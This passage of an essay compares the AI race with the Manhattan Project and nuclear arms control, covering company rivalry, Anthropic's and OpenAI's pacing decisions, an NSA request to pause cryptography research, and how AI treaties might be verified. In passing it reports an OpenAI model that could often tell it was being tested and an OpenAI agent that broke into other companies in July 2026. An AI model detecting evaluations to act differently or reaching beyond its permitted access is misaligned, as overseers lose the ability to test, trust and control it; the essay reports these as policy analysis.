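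With shared simulations, a government might not trust a forecast from a rival's system, and a model that can predict how an enemy will respond to a blockade is also useful for planning the blockade. Kreps's claim that secrecy causes miscalculation is more reliable. Governments could act on it without developing AI any faster, by publishing test results and the size of their largest training runs.

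## Companies as competitors, and the state's role

Private companies own most of the test results and training figures that Kreps has in mind, so the American government could publish few of them on its own authority. During the Second World War, the government owned the whole atomic bomb project. This difference affects who can slow a race in AI and what they would lose by doing so.

### One customer or many

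From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project and was the only customer for what it produced. General Groves chose the contractors, set their tasks and paid them from funds that only a few members of Congress knew about. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed Los Alamos, which received only about 4% of the money. Most of the rest went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

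Congress turned this wartime control into a legal monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. The act also made information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a scientist with no government contract. Passing it on with intent to harm the country could carry the death penalty. Private companies could not own a power reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

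AI companies earn money by letting as many people as possible use what they build. In 2025, most of Anthropic's revenue came from other businesses that put its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, contrasts this wide access with the Pentagon's standard of "surety" for nuclear weapons, which must be safe, secure and under positive control at all times. A company that held its models to that standard could sell very little. Companies do sometimes limit access temporarily, as Anthropic did when it at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users so that they could fix the security flaws the model could find.

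The sums involved have also grown. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in about 2019, Martin and Halina put the cost of the wartime project at $30 billion in prices at the time of writing, and said no AI project came near it. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, most of it for AI.

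| | Cost | Share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project, whole war | $2 billion | 0.9% |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | $650 billion | 2% |

Some of the companies' spending is abroad or has nothing to do with AI, but even half of it would be more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. The companies also expect to recover this spending from customers, so they lose revenue if they stop, whereas the Manhattan Project had no revenue.

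Martin and Halina's other points have lasted better. Physicists understood fission before the Army took over, and everyone at the first test knew that the bomb had worked, whereas there is no agreed test for AGI. The war had also gathered most of the leading experts on one side, under one employer, while AI researchers work for competing companies that respond to profit incentives.

### "Better us than them"

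In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

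The rival they feared was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. By September 2017 two of OpenAI's other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, were using the same argument against Musk. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, from creating an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the terms he wanted would let him create one himself.

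Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. When they announced their first large investment that May, they wrote about making AI more reliable and easier to understand, not about rivals. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company later called its position "a calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others.

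Musk followed in March 2023, when he registered his own AI company, xAI. That same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. When he launched xAI in July, its stated purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. But he also told an online audience that he would pause advanced AI if he could, and that because this was unrealistic, xAI would try to build it in a good way.

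These founders reasoned much as Frisch and Peierls had in 1940. The Western allies, who feared Germany, ended up with a single bomb project after Britain merged its programme into the American one in 1943. In AI, by contrast, fear of Google led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then helped to produce two more competitors.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it has never invoked the clause.

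The companies also know far more about one another than the Allies knew about Germany. They can try a rival's new model within hours of its release, and they hire one another's staff. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, employees of competing companies signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Los Alamos physicists could not have done with their German counterparts. "Pacing the Frontier" described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

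The most important difference from the nuclear race is that one government can make rules for all the American companies. Altman and Amodei can ask Congress to restrain their competitors along with themselves, whereas Frisch and Peierls had no court they could ask to stop Germany. That makes "someone will build it anyway" a weaker excuse between American companies than it was between countries at war. The excuse still partly holds for competition with Chinese companies, which Congress cannot regulate.

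Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued that if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds it quickly, and only 60% when anyone else does, the careful company makes a bad bet by dropping out alone. But a company that stays in the race may not win, and its presence may make the others hurry. If it has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. That gain disappears if the extra competition lowers the others' chance of getting it right from 60% to 50%.

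Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices, but its own racing to superintelligence encourages them to race too. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. The numbers also hold only if the company has judged itself correctly, and every founder in this history believed his own company was the careful one. Tan's saviour premium depends on that same belief.

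### Whether one company's restraint matters

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

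OpenAI had already made a similar exception in 2025, when it wrote that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Its conditions included announcing the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Both companies nevertheless slowed down later in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

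*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, set out a plan for slowing the whole industry. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's July breach could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. Anthropic immediately committed to one step of the plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The other steps were for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then for coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei called some forms of agreement between companies "legally challenging", since competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law.

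His example had some effect. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that in practice neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Companies seem more willing to copy a rival's restraint when they give up little by doing so.

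On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to align its behaviour better with what people intend. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

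He called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that it would make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so it can apply what it learns once training starts. He expects more from waiting periods, because they would apply again to every new model:

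| Waiting period before a new model may be used for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, because a waiting period slows the cycle in which AI improves AI, while a delay to one training run moves only one date. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement.

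Outsiders also cannot easily check what Anthropic did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

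On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited the promise it dropped in February. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor, but the charge is based on Anthropic's public record. The November delay only partly answers the charge. Anthropic can begin, extend or end such a delay as it sees fit, so rivals cannot plan around it as they could have with the old promise, in which Anthropic said in advance when it would stop.

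Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and the waiting period for all frontier companies. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was promoting a weaker draft bill in Congress in October. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic official said after the leak that the company would revise that part.

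### The case for a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the U.S. government would take over AGI development through some form of state project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the leading companies as partners or contractors. He thought no start-up could keep its secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that a technology able to overthrow governments should be under a military chain of command rather than a chief executive. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal was less sweeping because its multiyear contracts would leave the companies in private hands.

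The companies' own figures also support a single project. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies merged their work, their closest competitor would be a Chinese company that far behind, rather than another American company a few months behind, and they could spend some of that lead on safety.

This works only if the government wants to use the lead that way, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A national project could also convince Beijing that it was in a race it had not yet joined. For a national project to match the four companies' planned spending for 2026, Congress would have to appropriate more than half as much as it gives the Pentagon each year.

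Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's worry about leaving such decisions to individuals. American presidents can order a nuclear attack alone, but voters elect them, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies answer to investors instead. Gibbons concludes that the government should regulate every developer, and favors delaying the release of more capable models to allow time to deal with the dangers.

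The Manhattan Project gives little reason to think that state control brings accountability. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee looking into waste in war contracts, asked about the huge plant at Hanford. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. A secret AI project could give a few officials as much power as Aschenbrenner fears a few executives would have.

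Tooze objects to the comparison on different grounds. He thinks that invoking Los Alamos makes the AI race sound both urgent and reassuring, and so gives a sanitised picture of the danger. He finds it unprecedented that a technology with such consequences for world politics came from the private sector, out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. His argument is a good warning against assuming that someone in Washington is in charge, but it does not settle who should be. The United States took over its private railways during the First World War and handed them back in 1920, so a private origin does not rule out public control.

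Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better model than the bomb. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, and governments regulated it before it could work on a large scale. Amodei's proposals follow that pattern. In June 2026 he called for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His proposed rules would cover only developers that train very large models and have AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year.

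Regulation of this kind seems preferable to a state project if the government can enforce it. It would restrain the American companies without sending Beijing the signal that a crash programme would send. It would do less than a state project to prevent theft, and the risk of theft is Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for military security.

### A secret request to stop

The government already has more influence over the companies than these proposals suggest. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google made related progress. The companies reported their findings to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Intelligence officials feared,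 among other things, that China might steal the work.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, dates the request to some weeks before the story broke on 3 December. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied.

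On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published the same text, which confirmed the discoveries but did not mention a pause. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They named no vulnerable algorithms, but said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

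This resembles the situation in 1940, when American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on fission, more than that in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave the government legal power over their discoveries. The act made discoveries about nuclear weapons secret from the moment they were made, and no American law does the same for code-breaking. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, wanted to patent, but the government withdrew the order after he protested in public. From the early 1980s the agency asked researchers to send it their papers for comment, and they were free to ignore its advice.

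The companies had their own reasons to cooperate over cryptography. They and their customers rely on the same encryption, and criminals could have used the companies' methods. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon better illustrates what happens when a company objects. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost its defence contract after refusing to relax its limits on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label the courts ruled unlawful. Groves's contractors had no comparable dispute with the Army in 1943 over how it would use the bomb, partly because most of them did not know what they were making.

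VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. If he is right, the administration has privately slowed some models while publicly refusing a slowdown. Amodei wants the government to have that power, but under a defined process that prevents arbitrary and secretive decisions. Secrecy also reduces the benefit, because Chinese officials have no reason to hold back a model in response if they cannot see that the US has held one back.

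## Agreements to limit a race and how they are checked

A government has little reason to match a rival's restraint unless it can see that the rival is holding back. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worried about this more than a year before the first atomic bomb test. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on joint control of atomic energy. He wanted a full exchange of information but did not say who would inspect what. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but had mainly led the president to think Bohr might be a security risk. Telling Stalin would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed, because Soviet spies had already reported on the project.

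### Three plans for controlling the atom

In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants, with Oppenheimer as their leading physicist, to design a system of international control. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, delivered that March, they argued that inspection alone would probably not work, because an inspector at a government's uranium plant would have to judge whether that government secretly meant to build bombs. They proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb fuel. Any such plant in national hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, other governments would also have plants on theirs.

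The financier Bernard Baruch turned the report into the official American proposal. Truman had chosen him partly because conservatives in Congress trusted him. On 14 June Baruch told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no great power able to veto the punishment. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that put the steps in the opposite order.

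| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | Set up the authority, to which the United States hands over bombs and plants in stages | Survey uranium resources, including Soviet ones | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The authority | The authority, with mining and refining left to private companies | National governments |
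| If a country cheats | Other countries have warning and plants of their own | Punishment without a veto | Its own laws apply, and the veto stays |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

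Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered far less. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, however the Security Council voted. In December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet support.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes might each have been enough. Stalin was committed to his own bomb after Hiroshima and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Many American officials wanted atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army, and expected to stay ahead for years. American policy was also muddled, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

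The cause most relevant to later agreements is a conflict between openness and security. Suppose American officials would have trusted a ban only if inspectors could visit 60% of Soviet industrial sites, while Stalin feared that opening more than 20% would show American bombers what to hit. No amount of access would then have satisfied both. Zaidi and Dafoe's account of Soviet motives is less certain than their account of American ones, because they relied mainly on other historians, who have written much less about Soviet policy. Still, Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have given up making the bomb.

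### What made limits possible

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into modest steps. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the ban needed no on-site inspections. The treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. The United States wanted seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three.

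Satellites then made it possible to check limits on missiles, as air sampling had done for limits on tests. From the 1960s each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines without asking permission. In the 1972 agreements both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The agreements capped missile launchers but not warheads, which satellites could not see. Both sides then competed by putting several warheads on each missile.

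By 1972 the two sides also had roughly equal forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes early American policy as an attempt to lock in a lead. Much of that lead was gone by the early 1960s, but both sides kept seeking an advantage with larger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the resulting instability led to arms control. A freeze between equals was easier for Moscow to accept than Baruch's plan, which would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had the only bombs.

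*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, finds this period encouraging because the first caps later led to real cuts. It also says that the power a country gives up in arms control is "largely symbolic". That does not fit 1946, when an agreement would have required Stalin to give up both his bomb project and the secrecy that hid his weakness.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less of the superpowers. In 1963 Kennedy had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. Both governments therefore gained if other countries did not acquire nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted IAEA inspections. In return they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers, which kept their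 weapons, promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

### How the INF Treaty worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, brought the most thorough checks. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, both nuclear and conventional.

Each side first declared where all its missiles, launchers and support sites were, and supplied photographs and measurements of every type. In July and August 1988 inspectors visited the declared sites to check the lists. After that, each country could make twenty surprise visits a year, a quota that later fell to fifteen and then ten. A team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time to move a hidden missile unit.

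Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. Crews burned them, blew them up, crushed them or, in some early cases, launched them. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could first remove and keep the nuclear device and the guidance system, so the treaty reduced the number of missiles but not necessarily the number of nuclear devices.

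New production was harder to check. The factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, with a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At missile bases, inspectors had to tell the two types apart inside closed canisters. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors did this with a neutron detector. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutrons along the canister differed. The inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister or seeing how the warhead worked. Measurements like this, which reveal almost nothing beyond the fact being checked, are the best remedy yet found for the conflict that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

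The INF Treaty's verification system had gaps. The Soviet Union had quietly supplied some SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and American officials learned of this only in 1990. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

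New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side eighteen inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries can still count each other's silos, bombers and submarines by satellite, but no treaty now limits their long-range forces or lets inspectors check how many warheads a missile carries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban remain in force.

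China, which is enlarging its arsenal, was never part of New START, and bringing it into a successor treaty would be difficult. If the United States, Russia and China each insisted on having as many weapons as the other two combined, all three could get what they wanted only if none of them had any weapons.

### What inspectors would have to check in AI

Many proposals for AI treaties treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium and plutonium. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), one of the proposals Hatz reviews, follows the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fairly closely. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly keep chips from countries that refused to join. In this analogy, data centres would correspond to enrichment plants and model weights to warheads.

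| Nuclear | AI | What they share | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Scarce, with few producers | Chips emit no radiation, and developers need fewer of them over time |
| Enrichment plants | Data centres | Large and hungry for power | Permitted and forbidden work look alike |
| Warheads | Model weights | The finished product | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

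A border guard with a radiation detector has some chance of finding plutonium, but an AI chip emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. Inspectors would have to use records to trace each chip from the few factories that make the most advanced ones to its owner. Their job is a little easier because hidden chips become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

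A cheat still needs about as much plutonium to build a bomb as in 1945, but needs less computing every year to train an equally capable AI model. The plutonium bomb of 1945 contained about six kilograms, and the IAEA still raises an alarm if eight are missing. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by roughly a factor of three a year as developers found better methods. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A fixed limit on chips would therefore permit more dangerous systems every year. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit would delay it but could not prevent it indefinitely.

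It is easier to find a data centre than to tell what it has been used for. An enrichment plant leaves physical evidence of what it has made. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran with cloths and found particles of highly enriched uranium, though much of it had come in on imported equipment. Training a forbidden model leaves no such residue in a data centre, and the same chips may have been used to answer customers' questions the day before.

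In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check limits on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the records. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time. But sampling works only on chips inspectors know about. Iraq was able to hide its nuclear programme in the 1980s partly because the IAEA visited only the sites Iraq had declared.

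Of the things an AI treaty might limit, model weights are the least like missiles. Destroying a missile is permanent, but a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that its owner had deleted every copy. The INF Treaty offers a precedent for working around this problem, because it eliminated missiles but left their warheads in existence. An AI treaty could similarly control the chips needed to run models at scale, without trying to control stolen or hidden weights. This would be less secure than the INF Treaty, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

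Inspectors could not tell how dangerous a model was even from perfect records of chips. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet offer evidence of harmful behaviour that all experts would accept. For now, a treaty could limit how much computing a developer uses, but it could hardly limit what the resulting system might do.

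### Whether the checks could be good enough

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing a developer's secrets, as neutron detectors did for nuclear weapons. Governments would also need to set up an inspection system early, even if it was incomplete, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA grew this way, starting with weak powers in 1957, taking on a much larger task under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gaining wider access to undeclared sites after it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

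Baker's conclusion depends on conditions, one of which becomes less likely to hold over time. His comparison will no longer apply if developers can soon train dangerous systems on a thousand ordinary chips.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are much more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look the same and are spread throughout the economy. Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station revealed little about their tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examined a leading AI model closely enough to rule out military use might learn commercial secrets and weaknesses in a country's defences. They therefore consider the idea of an IAEA for AI models fundamentally flawed.

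Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike in the early 1960s. The superpowers later moved their missiles into hardened silos and kept space rockets on open launch pads. They had military and engineering reasons for this, but it also made the two easy to tell apart. Governments could similarly require military AI to run on separate hardware and networks, or to carry a technical mark that civilian models lack. Vaynman and Volpe expect an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce such standards. Companies would join to gain access to government contracts and get help with the cost of compliance.

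Clearly marking AI weapons could make an arms race in them easier to monitor, but it does little about loss of control. The OpenAI agent that broke into other companies in July 2026 was not a military system, so marking weapons would not have helped. The dead zone may also be smaller than Vaynman and Volpe think. An inspector checking only how much computing went into a training run does not need to learn what the model is for, so a limit on the size of training runs would require less intrusion than a ban on military uses.

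### Waiting for mutual vulnerability

Even with good checks, governments would need a reason to agree. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz summarises, contrast the Baruch Plan, which would have preserved American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They consider a broad agreement on AI unlikely until the leading powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable and what each would gain from restraint. Trump's public position, which is much like what American officials said in 1946, supports their view. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

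Waiting is dangerous, however. By 1968 the superpowers had about 39,000 warheads between them and had already been through the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues argue for acting now, before talk of a race draws China into one. Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither superpower had stationed any. But neither badly wanted to, whereas many officials think superintelligence would be very valuable.

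Boudreaux's condition may also be easier to meet for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had to build thousands of bombs before the United States was vulnerable to it. Even a country far ahead in AI can be vulnerable to its own systems, or to a rival's system that nobody controls. Leaders who believed this would share an interest in limits even without parity. Inspections would let each side confirm that the other had stopped, as a stag hunt requires. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats of sabotage to bring states to that point.

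Countries could start sharing safety research before they agree on limits. Rendall and colleagues note that no country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. But sharing can also give away secrets. In a study that Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding looked at such cases and found that the more complex a safety technology was, the more the two sides had to trust each other to share it.

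### Proposals and talks in 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Owners of more than sixteen top-end chips of that period, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also ban some research, because better methods would undermine the limit on computing. The research ban would arguably be harder to check than anything in the INF Treaty, since research may need only a few people and modest equipment. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

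Newer proposals include *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, and William MacAskill's call for a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite both among plans for international restrictions on superintelligence or a moratorium on frontier AI. Other proposals draw on the Acheson-Lilienthal idea and would give an international body a monopoly on the most advanced AI research. Fujimoto and Benz doubt the time is right for formal arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They point to measures that build confidence through openness without setting limits.

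The U.S. and Chinese governments have taken steps of that smaller kind. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue's name refers to AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence." The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

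The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then announced a more specific understanding about military AI. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets in a small attack. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans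 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer still, with Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It would be very hard to check, because an outside observer of a missile strike can't tell whether an officer studied the target for an hour or just approved the software's recommendation.

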